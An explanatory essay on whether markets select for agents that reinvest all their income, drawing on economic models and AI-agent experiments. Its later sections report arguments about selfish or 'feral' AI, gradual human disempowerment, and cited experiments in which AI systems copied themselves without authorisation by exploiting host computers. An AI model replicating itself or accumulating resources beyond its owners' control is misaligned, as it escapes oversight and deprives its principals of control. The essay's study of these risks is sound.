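# Why agents that reinvest everything may not come to own everything

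## The argument that pure reinvestors win

An agent that owns income-earning assets can spend the income or use it to buy more assets. The agent could be a household, a firm, a university endowment or a piece of software with a brokerage account. Its reinvestment rate, written s, is the share of its income that it puts back into income-earning assets. A household that lives on three quarters of its dividends and buys shares with the rest has a reinvestment rate of 0.25. A pure reinvestor has a rate of 1. It buys things only to earn more money, which can include a roof repair or the services of a good accountant.

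Market selection is the process by which agents whose wealth grows faster come to dominate a market, whatever their intentions. It acts on wealth share, an agent's wealth divided by all wealth, so an agent can get richer every year while its share falls. Differential accumulation means that one agent's wealth grows faster than another's, so that its share rises.

The idea is more than seventy years old in economics. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, trace it to a dispute over whether real managers could do the calculations that textbook firms do. Chicago economists, most famously Milton Friedman, replied that managers didn't need to, because a business that happens to act like a profit maximiser gains the resources to expand, while one that doesn't loses them. Applied to reinvestment, the argument is that agents that reinvest all their income grow fastest and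 so end up owning nearly everything.

### The arithmetic

Suppose every agent earns the same return r on its wealth and reinvests a constant fraction s of what it earns. Its wealth W then grows at the rate s × r, compounding continuously:

W(t) = W(0) · exp(s r t)

Dividing this expression for agent A by the same expression for agent B gives the ratio of their wealth:

WA(t) / WB(t) = [WA(0) / WB(0)] · exp((sA − sB) r t)

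If A reinvests more than B, the exponent grows without limit and A's wealth share tends to 1. A's starting wealth affects only how long this takes.

An agent with 1% of all wealth and s = 1 has to grow 99-fold relative to an agent with 99% and s = 0.8 to reach parity. At a return of 20% a year, the gap in their growth rates is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percentage points. The natural logarithm of 99 is about 4.6, so parity takes about 4.6 / 0.04 = 115 years. After another 115 years, the pure reinvestor holds 99%. Parity takes about 23 years at a return of 100% a year, and about 460 years at 5%, which is nearer to what investors are used to. A lot can happen to a fortune in 460 years, but 23 years is less than one career, which is why this old and rather academic arithmetic is being discussed again alongside forecasts of very fast growth.

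With many agents, the growth rate of any one agent's share is r times the difference between its own reinvestment rate and the wealth-weighted average rate. This is the replicator dynamics, the standard equation in biology for how types spread through a population. The economist Norman derives the same dynamics for consumption shares in a market where traders have logarithmic utility. A high reinvestment rate therefore doesn't guarantee a growing share. An agent with s = 0.95 gains share while the average is 0.8, but its share shrinks once the growth of the pure reinvestors pushes the average above 0.95.

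By the time of parity, the spender's wealth in the example has grown 99⁴-fold, or about 96 million times, and the whole economy has grown about 190 million times. A higher r brings the date forward but doesn't change either figure. An agent that reinvests a fixed positive fraction of its income never gets poorer, so the pure reinvestor can overtake it only by outgrowing it. The example therefore requires the return to stay constant throughout this growth, which is a demanding assumption.

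### From Ramsey's conjecture to a proof

Formal models drop both simplifications. Households choose how much to save, and the return depends on how much capital there is.

Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, assumed that families live forever, that the amount of labour stays constant, and that each family discounts future enjoyment at its own constant rate. A family whose discount rate is below the rate of interest keeps raising its spending as its savings earn returns. If its discount rate is above the rate of interest, it uses up its capital and borrows, and its spending falls. The economy can reach equilibrium only when every family is at one extreme or the other, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". Ramsey used "bliss" to mean the highest conceivable satisfaction, which he assumed a finite income could buy, so his thrifty families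 eventually stop accumulating.

A couple of pages earlier he considers a less often quoted case, in which people care nothing for their heirs, start work without capital and spend their savings on an annuity. No class then comes to own all the capital. People of each type save when young and run down their savings when old, so the total capital held by each type stays steady. The conjecture therefore requires dynasties or other owners that don't die.

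Ramsey considered only the steady state. Becker (1980) did the same in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, adding the rule that no household may hold negative capital. He proved that the model has exactly one steady state, in which the most patient household owns all the capital and everyone else lives on wages. He did not establish whether an economy that starts elsewhere would reach that state.

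Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, proved that the most patient household eventually owns everything in a model where a finite number of households live for ever, foresee all future prices, can't borrow and can't influence the market. One household is strictly more patient than the rest, and the return on capital falls as total capital grows. Every equilibrium reaches a date after which that household owns everything, and the economy settles down to Becker's steady state. The proof is for continuous time, and the result doesn't always hold when households decide once per period. For that version, theorists had already found equilibria that cycle or behave chaotically, one in which an impatient household's capital never dies away, and one in which the most patient household's capital repeatedly returns to zero. Borrowing makes the outcome harsher. Mitra and Sorger cite a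 1982 result by Bewley that in complete markets, where households can pledge their future wages, all but the most patient end up consuming nothing.

The household that wins in this model is patient but does not reinvest everything. In the steady state, the return after depreciation has fallen to that household's discount rate, and from then on it consumes all its net income. A pure reinvestor in the same economy would keep adding capital until the return no longer covered depreciation, and by then every household with a positive discount rate would have run its holdings down to nothing. Unlike in the arithmetic above, impatient households run down their capital instead of merely growing more slowly, so the takeover does not require a 190-million-fold expansion and can happen even in an economy that has stopped growing.

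In a later paper, *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin (2025) study an economy in which capital and labour are substitutes. They prove that it has a single stationary outcome, in which either the most patient agents own all the capital or less patient agents also own some. Public debt, a tax on labour income or a subsidy to capital moves the economy from concentrated to shared ownership.

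There is some historical evidence of selection for patience. Real risk-free interest rates have declined over millennia, and Stefanski and Trew (2019) explain the decline partly by the spread of patient dynasties. In their model, these dynasties spread because patient people have more children, not because their share of wealth grows.

### When traders disagree about the future

The families in Ramsey's model know the future. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) studied which traders survive when the future is uncertain and traders hold different beliefs about it. They found that discount factors and beliefs together determine who survives in any allocation where nobody can gain without somebody else losing. A trader's discount factor, β, is the weight they give to the next period's enjoyment relative to this period's, so a more patient trader has a β closer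 to 1.

In their 2008 survey, Blume and Easley combine patience and accuracy in a survival index, log β minus a measure of how far the trader's probabilities are from the true ones. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes, meaning its consumption tends to zero. A trader can therefore make up for some inaccuracy with patience, and vice versa. A trader with logarithmic utility consumes the fraction 1 − β of its wealth each period and invests the rest. If two such traders, A and B, have the same beliefs, the ratio of A's wealth to B's is multiplied by βA/βB each period, which is the discrete-time version of the wealth-ratio formula. For example, a trader who consumes 1% of its wealth per period and starts with 1% of the market overtakes one who consumes 5% and starts with the other 99% after about 111 periods.

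These results assume that markets are complete, meaning traders can buy a claim on every possible contingency, and that total resources stay within fixed bounds. The survey shows that in an economy that grows without bound, a trader's survival also depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value for that trader. If growth is fast enough, a trader who satiates slowly can end up owning everything, even against a more patient one. When markets are incomplete, optimists can bid asset prices so high that well-informed traders sensibly choose to consume more now, and their low saving then drives them out. The survey credits Beker and Chattopadhyay with an example in which a patient trader with correct beliefs disappears.

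An earlier result fits pure reinvestors best. In 1992 Blume and Easley described each trader by two rules, one for how much to save and one for what to buy, rather than by preferences. In their model, the market selects for traders whose share of wealth has the highest expected growth rate. A trader achieves that rate by saving at the highest rate in the market and dividing those savings among assets in proportion to their true probabilities of paying off. If only one trader does this, that trader eventually owns everything, even if the trader has no reason for following these rules.

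### Why full automation changes the case

If the argument is this strong, someone should already own everything. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Philip Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch, and Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host, offer an explanation of why nobody does and why that may change. They start from Thomas Piketty's 2013 claim that inequality tends to rise without end because the rich save more and earn more on their savings. They think he was wrong about the past.

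Their reason is that capital has needed labour. A worker with two hands gains little from a third hammer. As owners accumulate capital, each unit earns less, and workers earn more because they are scarcer relative to capital. If the return falls fast enough, total income from capital falls too. Trammell and Patel compare the owners of capital to owners of oases in a desert. Each can gain by digging another well, but if they all dig until the desert is a swamp, water becomes nearly worthless and the benefit goes to everyone who drinks it. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not readily substitute for labour, at least in the United States.

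This correction, however, changes incomes and has little effect on who owns capital. Mitra and Sorger's model also has falling returns and rising wages, yet the most patient household still ends up with all the capital. Rising wages made that ownership matter less and gave people without capital something to save from. The fortunes ended mostly for other reasons. In a 2026 interview, Patel's *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Trammell described "dissipation shocks", in which the heirs squandered the money or it went to a foundation that spent it.

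Full automation would remove the correction. Full automation means that machines can do all work, so output can grow by adding capital alone. Trammell and Patel's definition is a little looser. It requires that capital is abundant and that every good and service, or a close substitute, could be automated, so people might still work, perhaps at very high wages. In such an economy robots build more robots, the return on capital needn't fall as they multiply, and nearly all income goes to the robots' owners. If everyone faced the same tax rate, suffered no shocks, saved at the same rate and earned the same return, inequality would settle at a high level. Trammell and Patel suggest a Gini coefficient for income of perhaps 0.95, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means that one person receives everything. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. But people save at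 different rates, so the gap would keep widening.

Proponents of this argument expect the wealth to go to those who start out richest, who are most patient or at least save as if they were, who take the right amount of risk, and who can best commit themselves and their heirs to keep saving and investing this way. The right amount of risk is roughly the amount given by the Kelly rule, a formula for sizing bets so that wealth grows fastest in the long run. The question of which risk attitudes competition favours is separate from the question of reinvestment.

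Starting out rich is on the list because Trammell and Patel think large investors will earn higher returns, through access to private firms and through investigations that only a big fund can afford. This weakens the simple argument, because when returns differ, the growth rates to compare are sA × rA and sB × rB. An agent that spends a fifth of its income (s = 0.8) and earns 25% grows as fast as a pure reinvestor that earns 20%. Their scenario is therefore better evidence that wealth will concentrate than that those who spend nothing will win. They want progressive taxes on capital to prevent this concentration.

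In the interview, Patel extended the argument from rich families to AI systems and the firms that contain them. He argued that no AI has to rebel. If some of these agents prefer growth to anything they could buy, and they meet the conditions for selection, then selection will shift wealth to them. Alex Imas, who directs work on the economics of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, doubted that preferences work like this. He said people accumulate wealth partly to be admired and then spend it, as the old titans of industry did when they built libraries. That describes most rich people fairly well, but the argument requires only a few exceptions, and Imas granted that he had no answer to that version. Trammell added that such exceptions already exist. Dissipation seems to me the harder problem for the argument, because it affects exceptional accumulators as well as ordinary ones.

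### Keeping account of the forces

Taxes, levies and losses all change the growth rate of wealth, and one equation can hold them:

g = s(1 − τ)r − w − h

Here g is the yearly growth rate of an agent's wealth, τ is the tax rate on returns, w is a yearly levy on wealth, and h is the expected yearly loss to seizure or failure. With r = 20%, τ = 25%, w = 1% and h = 2%, a pure reinvestor grows at 12% a year and an agent with s = 0.8 grows at 9%. The loss term describes a class of agents better than a single agent. If a thousand pure reinvestors each run a 2% yearly risk of ruin, the class loses about 2% of its wealth a year, though each member will eventually be ruined.

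In that example the levy and the losses affect both agents equally, so they don't change the gap between their growth rates. Only the tax on returns narrows that gap, from 4 percentage points to 3, which delays parity in the 1%-against-99% case from 115 years to about 153. A force of this kind slows the reinvestors, and may slow them so much that other events intervene first, but it doesn't change where the process would end if it continued.

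The result changes when the penalty rises with the reinvestment rate. Suppose, for illustration, that agents who reinvest more attract more attacks, and that the yearly loss is 12.5% of wealth times s squared, where s is the share of income reinvested. If the return r is 20% and there are no taxes, the pure reinvestor grows at 7.5% a year and the agent with s = 0.8 grows at 8%. The reinvestment rate at which an agent's wealth share grows fastest has fallen from 1 to 0.8. In general, it falls below 1 when the last bit of reinvestment adds more to losses than to after-tax returns. Selection still operates, and in this example an agent who spends a fifth of their income may still end up with nearly everything.

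A penalty can also depend on size. Suppose each agent pays a yearly levy on its wealth, at a rate of 8% times its share of all wealth, again with r = 20% and reinvestment rates of 1 and 0.8. When the pure reinvestor holds three quarters of all wealth, it pays 6% and its rival pays 2%. The difference of 4 points cancels its advantage, and its share stops rising. The levy therefore limits the share of a single pure reinvestor, but it doesn't limit the combined share of many. If ten equal pure reinvestors take the place of the one, none of them ever pays more than 0.8%, which is too little to stop the ten from taking everything between them.

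## What must hold before markets can select for reinvestment

The wealth-ratio formula assumes that each agent's reinvestment rate is constant, but real owners change their minds, die, or hand over to someone with other plans. Whether markets select for high reinvestment depends on conditions that the formula assumes, and biologists have had a short list of these conditions for decades.

### From organisms to fortunes

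In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions. Individuals must vary (variation), the variants must survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness), and offspring must resemble their parents in the traits that cause the difference (heredity). None of these conditions refers to genes, so they can apply to software or to bank balances. *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, sets them out and then applies them to AI.

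Selection requires variation, which here means that agents reinvest at different rates. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes a family of models in which every investor reinvests the same fraction of their winnings. Selection in those models can favour one way of choosing assets over another, but it can't favour higher reinvestment rates.

Differential fitness requires two things. An agent needs a surplus that it controls, since an agent that earns only enough to cover its costs has nothing to reinvest. Its wealth must also grow because of its reinvestment rate. If fortunes grow mostly through luck or other people's money, agents that reinvest more may do no better than the rest.

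Heredity is the hardest condition to apply to wealth, because a fortune grows without having offspring. Boudry and Friederich count growth without clear reproduction, as in empires, among the marginal cases of Darwinian evolution. But *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to show that selection can change a population whose members never reproduce. For wealth, the condition is that the same policy governs the money from year to year. An immortal agent that never changes its policy meets this condition automatically, while a family meets it only if the heirs are as thrifty as the founder.

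### How a leak can cancel selection

The Price equation, which George Price published in 1972, separates the effect of selection from the effect of imperfect inheritance. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it for types that reproduce at different rates and whose offspring may differ from them. With wealth in place of population, it becomes:

change in s̄ = Cov(f / f̄, s) + E[s′ − s]

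Here s̄ is the wealth-weighted average reinvestment rate, f is the factor by which an agent's wealth grows in a year, f̄ is the average of f, and s′ is the reinvestment rate that will apply to the same wealth next year. The covariance is the selection term, and it is positive when agents with high rates grow faster. The second term is the average change in the reinvestment rate, weighted by wealth at the end of the year. If f = 1 + s r, the selection term equals r · Var(s) / (1 + r s̄), so selection is fast when returns are high and agents' rates differ a lot.

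Suppose that pure reinvestors hold half of all wealth, agents who reinvest 80% of their income (s = 0.8) hold the other half, and the return is 20% a year. In one year the pure reinvestors' wealth grows by a factor of 1.20 and the others' by 1.16. The pure reinvestors then hold 50.85% of the total, and the average reinvestment rate has risen from 0.9 to about 0.9017. Suppose also that each year one sixtieth of the pure reinvestors' wealth passes to heirs or managers who spend a fifth of the income. This lowers the average by 0.5085 × 0.2 / 60, or about 0.0017, which cancels the rise from selection and returns the average to 0.9.

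The process in this example settles at a fifty-fifty split. If nobody ever switches back, the pure reinvestors' long-run share is 1 − (1 + r) / (0.2 r L), where L is the average number of years a fortune stays under the policy. If that expression is negative, the share is zero.

| Average life of the policy | Return of 5% | Return of 20% | Return of 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 0% | 0% | 67% |
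| 60 years | 0% | 50% | 83% |
| 100 years | 0% | 70% | 90% |
| 300 years | 65% | 90% | 97% |

A leak of this kind limits the pure reinvestors' combined share, however many of them there are. The dissipation shocks Trammell described are an extreme form of it. At a 5% return, a policy of reinvesting everything has to last more than 105 years on average for any pure reinvestors to remain in the long run, and few families manage that. At the returns some people expect from full automation, the policy only has to last one human career for pure reinvestors to hold most of the wealth.

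If one sixtieth of the spenders' wealth also switches to full reinvestment each year, the reinvestors' share of wealth at a 20% return settles at about 70% instead of 50%. So the second term of the equation can help selection as well as cancel it, and to predict the outcome, one has to know which way policies tend to drift.

### Firms

Friedman's version of the selection argument favours firms that act like profit maximisers. Armen Alchian's 1950 version is less demanding, because a firm only has to make a profit and do better than its actual rivals. "As in a race, the award goes to the relatively fastest", he wrote, even if all the competitors loaf. For reinvestment, this means that if the thriftiest firm in an industry keeps 70% of its profit, selection favours 70%, and it cannot push the rate to 100% until some firm keeps all of its profit.

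Sidney Winter proposed a mechanism for the idea in 1964, and later developed it with Richard Nelson. Firms in their model finance expansion from retained earnings, the profit they keep instead of paying out to their owners. The most profitable firms have the most to retain, so they grow fastest and come to dominate the market. Nelson and Winter assumed that prices are fixed and that every firm has the same technology, which guarantees that one kind of firm is always the fittest.

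Blume and Easley dropped the assumption of fixed prices in a 2002 paper. Once prices respond to what firms produce, the profitability of each kind of firm depends on how much capital the other kinds have, so the ranking can change as capital moves. They found that only profit maximisers persist in any steady state, but that the process may never reach one, and that inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones along the way. Firms with a high reinvestment rate can also be driven out, because reinvestment multiplies whatever return a firm earns, and that return falls if prices fall as the firm grows.

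The link between retaining profit and growing is also weak because firms can raise money from outside. A firm that pays out all its profit can still grow if investors put the money back in. In the extreme case that Blume and Easley describe, markets are complete and all investors have correct expectations. Nobody then funds a firm that fails to maximise profit, so selection is instant and does not depend on retained earnings. If some investors are mistaken, they may fund such firms, and how those firms fare then depends on how their backers fare.

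Heredity looks like the weakest of the conditions. A firm's board sets its payout policy, and a new board can quickly reverse it. Firms also copy each other. Boudry and Friederich point out that this mixes the lines of descent, which makes evolution among firms less Darwinian. Copying can spread full reinvestment through an industry without changing who owns what. If every firm copies it, the variation disappears and no firm gains on the others.

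These results are theoretical, and the 2007 survey contains no measurement of how fast retained earnings shift market share between real firms. By a rough estimate from the Price equation, selection raises the average reinvestment rate by about half a percentage point per decade if rates have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the return is 5%. A single change in dividend taxes or management fashion could easily have a larger effect. At a 20% return, the average rises by nearly two points per decade, which is still slow compared with the timescale of a business plan. The case for strong selection among ordinary firms therefore depends on very long periods in which little else changes, which are rare.

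### Who owns what an AI agent earns

An AI agent that trades shares or sells its services normally uses accounts that belong to a person or a company. The owner can withdraw the earnings, rewrite the instructions or switch the agent off. An agent in this position has no surplus of its own, so the owner's reinvestment rate is the one that matters.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a post responding to a paper on how humans might gradually lose influence, bases an objection on this. If AIs earn no wages, all income comes from capital and goes to the humans who own that capital. The post also argues that competition doesn't push towards AI ownership, because a human owner can let AIs make as much money as possible, without any oversight, and still own the money. That seems right, since competition favours owners who delegate, and they can delegate the management of a fortune without giving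 it away.

The objection is strong against the claim that AIs will end up rich, but much weaker against the argument about pure reinvestors, because a human owner, a foundation or a company can also be a pure reinvestor. Delegation may even fix the weak point in how fortunes are inherited, because an instruction to reinvest everything doesn't fade over time, as long as nobody with the power to change it wants to.

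Even if the law let AI agents keep what they earn, the same post argues that their wages might fall to subsistence level, which for an AI is the price of the computing power it runs on. Owners of computers can quickly run more copies, and the copies would compete until no wage exceeded that price, leaving agents nothing to save.

The argument is sound for agents that start with nothing. Let y be an agent's yearly wage, c its yearly computing bill, and W its wealth. Its wealth grows each year by s × (y − c + rW). When competition makes y equal to c, an agent with W = 0 stays at zero, whatever its reinvestment rate s. An agent that already owns capital still grows at the rate s × r, as in the simple formula. So subsistence wages prevent agents from building a fortune out of wages, but they don't hold back an agent that got its first capital by gift, by luck or by being early. Competition is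 also seldom complete enough to make y equal to c. It pushes down the profits of companies too, yet some companies earn well above their costs for decades because of their scale or because everybody else already uses their product.

### Machines that favour making machines

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which machines use a fixed supply of electricity to produce consumer goods and more machines. Humans own everything, and ownership and wages play no role in the model. Each machine runs software with a parameter h, and it devotes the first h units of its output to new machines and the rest to consumer goods. New machines carry the same software, apart from occasional small errors. In the efficient economy, each machine builds exactly one replacement for itself and devotes the rest of its output to consumer goods.

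The parameter h works much like a reinvestment rate, and it is inherited through the software. If nothing stops it, a machine that builds 1.01 replacements each round has about 2.7 times as many descendants after 100 rounds as an efficient machine, which builds 1.

Prices can stop markets from selecting for reinvestment. If buyers can read the software exactly, they pay less for machines that overproduce machines, and firms that own such machines deploy fewer of them. Ely and Szentes prove that the efficient economy is then stable and the overproducing machines disappear.

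They then suppose that buyers see only a noisy signal of what a machine produces. A machine that deviates a little is hard to tell from an efficient one, so its price hardly falls. As the deviation gets smaller, its reproductive advantage shrinks, but the price penalty shrinks much faster, so for small enough deviations the advantage always exceeds the penalty. Unless the signal is perfect, machines that deviate slightly can therefore always invade an efficient economy. Only one competitive equilibrium is stable against such invasions, and in it machines make only machines and humans consume nothing.

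This extreme conclusion depends on strong assumptions. Firms judge machines only through the market signal, and consumers play almost no part. The result also concerns stability and doesn't include a timescale, so the tiny errors that escape detection might take a very long time to add up. A regulator who noticed the supply of consumer goods falling year after year could respond with tools other than the price of used machines. Still, the model is a counterexample to the claim that AI must own property before selection can favour reinvestment in an AI economy, because its owners are human and they lose their consumption through purchases that each looked sensible.

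### Do copies and successors keep the policy?

Heredity may be weak among AIs even though software can copy itself almost perfectly, because a successful AI may well be replaced by something better, which may have little in common with it. Harris built his model for this case. Each program designs successors, in a process that never returns to an earlier design. Humans decide how much computing power each program's descendants get, and that allocation is the program's fitness.

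Without further assumptions, average fitness needn't rise. Harris gives the example of a line of programs in which each designs exactly one successor, slightly less fit than itself. With only one program in each generation, there is nothing to select between, and fitness can fall to zero.

Long-run success depends on what Harris calls the lineage exponent. If Z(t) is the total size of a program's line of descent after t generations, the exponent is the limit of Z(t)^(1/t), the average factor by which the line grows per generation. Suppose the return is 20%. An agent that reinvests everything this year, but whose successors all reinvest 60%, has a lineage exponent of 1.12. An agent that reinvests 80% (s = 0.8), and whose successors all do the same, has an exponent of 1.16, so its line takes over.

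The distinction between a line and a policy matters for the leaking fortunes above. With a 20% return and a leak of one sixtieth a year, the line founded by a pure reinvestor grows by a factor of 1.18 a year and the spenders' line by 1.16. The founder's successors end up with nearly everything, but half of that wealth belongs to successors who have become spenders.

Harris also identifies a condition that restores the simple result. Average fitness converges to the highest value that any line can reach if fitness has an upper bound and every program has at least some fixed chance, however small, of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and only ever produces further copies of itself. For wealth, this means that leaky inheritance stops mattering once a small part of each fortune goes into a vehicle that nobody can change. The locked part grows at the full rate and eventually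 outgrows the rest. For human families such a vehicle would be a perpetual trust, and for an AI agent it could be code that reinstalls itself unaltered. But a locked policy can't adapt, so the result assumes that the policy stays the fittest one.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, consider agents that change their own behaviour on purpose. Their agents choose between two actions, one of which pays off with probability p each generation while the other pays off otherwise. A line whose members choose the first action a fraction f of the time grows, in logarithms, at an average rate of

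log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

per generation, where m is the number of offspring of a successful individual. The rate is highest when f = p. With p = 0.6, a line that splits its members evenly loses about 2% of growth per generation.

Lo and Zhao compare how fast populations close such a gap after the environment changes. Under plain Darwinian selection, behaviour is fixed at birth, and adaptation can take arbitrarily long if the best behaviour starts out rare. Under what they call Lamarckian evolution, individuals learn and pass on what they learned, so it no longer matters how rare the best behaviour was at the start. Agents that also generate several variants of themselves and keep the best one adapt faster still, if learning works well enough. On the easiest problems, the gain grows roughly as 2 log n, where n is the number of variants, so a hundred variants give roughly twice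 the gain of ten. On hard problems, the gain levels off.

Pure reinvestors needn't exist at the start, since agents that look for the fastest-growing policy can find it themselves. This removes one of Lewontin's conditions in the case of reinvestment. But Lo and Zhao also show that when agents judge their variants by the wrong target, they reach the wrong behaviour sooner if they search more. An agent that scores itself by the income it pays its owner will get better at paying out. Selection on actual wealth still works against that agent, but may take many generations to have a noticeable effect.

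### Breeding or running wild

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition between developers will meet Lewontin's conditions. There are many AI systems, they differ in fitness, and people copy the features of the successful ones. He expected selection to produce selfish systems that seek power and resources.

Boudry and Friederich accept that the conditions hold but reject the conclusion. Dog breeding also meets the conditions, yet it has produced many meek and obedient animals, because breeders decide which dogs have puppies. AI is domesticated in the same sense, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself in the wild with small variations. Engineers also make large deliberate changes and share them across product lines, which further weakens the analogy with natural selection. Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become very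 dangerous if they "go feral", meaning that they reproduce without human control.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two biologists and an AI researcher, think that case is closer than it looks. In *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. Boudry notes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that the first corresponds to domestication and the second to going feral. In their July 2026 letter *Reply to Boudry*, the three argue that breeding can go wrong too, because developers judge complex systems by their behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers.

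Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that breeders judged dogs by their behaviour for millennia without knowing any genetics. He adds that a deployed model's future spread doesn't depend on how well it deceives anyone, so the feedback loop that gives genes something like interests is missing. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so the two sides disagree mainly about how near the danger is. This is partly why Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, ask for a measurable test of when a system has become evolvable.

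This dispute matters less for reinvestment than for selfishness. Breeders get the traits they select for, as with the dogs bred to fight that Boudry and Friederich mention. An investor who keeps whichever trading agent has grown its account the most is selecting for growth, and will favour full reinvestment if the agents decide how much to pay out. An investor who wants an income will select for payouts. Domestication therefore protects against pure reinvestors only to the extent that the people in charge want to spend. Feral agents have no owner to pay, so they can put whatever they earn beyond their running costs into more computing power and more copies, and their reinvestment rate would presumably be high from the start.

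### Selection in a simulated market

Much of this literature is theory, but an experiment from October 2026 shows that selection through bankruptcy can change AI agents quickly. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave populations of 20 agents one arithmetic problem a round for 25 rounds. The agents all ran the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

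One market fined agents 500 for each wrong answer. The other didn't penalize errors but charged agents 1 unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) they produced. Agents whose balance fell below zero left the market. To replace each one, the experimenters picked one of the five most profitable survivors and had the language model rewrite its prompt "with variation" for a newcomer. The agents never learned the payment rules, got no feedback and had no memory, so they couldn't plan for the market they were in.

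The team ran each condition ten times. They added a neutral condition with no payments. In each round of this condition, two randomly chosen agents left and randomly chosen parents supplied the new prompts.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
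| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the second market, although nobody penalised it. This happened because agents in this model get more answers right when they write out their working, and selection for short answers removed the working. The evolved prompts included "You are a silent calculator". In eight of the ten runs, the whole final population descended from one founder.

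The neutral condition corresponds to the inheritance term of the Price equation. Its rise in accuracy was not statistically significant, but Pilgrim and colleagues can't rule out that rewriting a prompt tends to make it more thorough. Using this condition as a baseline, they attribute three of the four changes in the markets to selection, all except the rise in token use in the market with fines. Without the neutral condition, a reader might have attributed the whole rise from 37% to 94% to selection.

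The experiment shows selection on prompts but provides little evidence about thrift. By the last round of the token market, the average agent still earned 100 and paid 160. The population survived only because each newcomer arrived with a fresh 1,000 units. Agents spread by outlasting their neighbours, and a large balance helped only by keeping an agent alive longer.

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a system closer to an economy, in which language-model agents bid for the right to take the next step in solving a problem. Each winner paid its bid to the agent that had acted before it, and collected any reward. Rich agents served as templates for new ones, and bankrupt agents were replaced. A population built on a small model improved from 15.9% to 57.0% on a mathematics test. Wealth mattered more here because it determined which prompts spread. But balances earned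 no return in either experiment, and agents could not choose whether to consume or invest their earnings. Every agent had the same reinvestment policy, so selection could not favour thriftier agents.

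## Diminishing returns and limited resources

The wealth-ratio formula assumes that the return on capital doesn't depend on how much capital there is. Returns usually fall as capital accumulates, and the effect on a pure reinvestor depends on whose return falls. Under common diminishing returns, everyone's return falls as total capital grows. When too many ships compete for the same cargo, for example, freight rates drop for every shipowner, including those who haven't bought new ships. Under own diminishing returns, an agent's return falls as its own capital grows, while its rivals' returns stay the same. A family that runs its restaurants in person may manage the twentieth one badly, but this doesn't reduce the profits of competing restaurants.

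### When everyone's return falls

Let R be the gross return on capital, before subtracting wear, and let δ be the share of capital that wears out each year. If s now stands for the reinvested share of gross income, an agent's wealth grows at the rate sR − δ.

Suppose capital wears out at a rate δ of 5% a year, and a pure reinvestor competes with agents who reinvest 80% of their gross income. At a gross return R of 25%, the pure reinvestor grows by 20% a year and the others by 15%. As capital accumulates, R falls. If the others own nearly all the capital, total capital levels off at R = 6.25%, where they reinvest only enough to replace what wears out. The pure reinvestor still grows by 1.25% a year, and its extra capital pushes R down further. At R = 5%, the pure reinvestor stops growing, while the others shrink by 1% a year because they reinvest 4% of their wealth and lose 5% to wear.

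The gap in growth rates has narrowed from 5 percentage points to 1 but has not closed, so the pure reinvestor's share of wealth still approaches 100%, as the most patient household's does in Becker's steady state. Once total capital has levelled off, the reinvestor takes about 380 years to go from 1% of all wealth to half.

This result requires the spenders to let their capital wear out. Many owners pay for repairs first and divide only the remainder between spending and investment. Their wealth grows at s(R − δ), which falls to zero for everyone when R falls to δ, so nobody's wealth shrinks. If the pure reinvestor's wealth has grown by a factor of G by then, the wealth of an owner with s = 0.8 has grown by G^0.8. The ratio of the reinvestor's wealth to that owner's has therefore risen by a factor of only G^0.2, or about 4 when G is 1,000. Common diminishing returns thus limit a pure reinvestor's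 lead over owners who maintain their capital, but not over owners who spend part of the repair budget. The impatient households in Ramsey's model are closer to the latter, because they run down their holdings.

Wages also protect spenders. Asano, Kolb and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent inequality and endogenous dynamics in a simple behavioral macroeconomic model*, let each household save the same fraction of its wages as of its capital income. A household with capital K and yearly wage w then follows

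dK/dt = (sR − δ)K + s w

When sR is below δ, the household's capital settles at s w / (δ − sR) instead of vanishing. For illustration, suppose that half of all households have s = 1, the other half have s = 0.8, and everyone earns the same wage. Suppose also that production follows the Cobb–Douglas formula, under which capital always receives the same share of income. The equation then gives these long-run results, whatever the rate of depreciation:

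| Capital's share of income | Share of capital owned by the pure reinvestors |
|---|---|
| 33% | 58% |
| 50% | 61% |
| 90% | 83% |
| 99% | 98% |

Capital's share of income has historically been between 20% and 40% in developed countries, so in this model pure reinvestors would have little advantage over others today. Full automation removes the protection that wages provide, because almost no income then goes to wages. Wages also protect people only if they save some of them. In Mitra and Sorger's model, impatient households earn wages but choose not to save from them, and end up with no capital.

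### When only the large earn less

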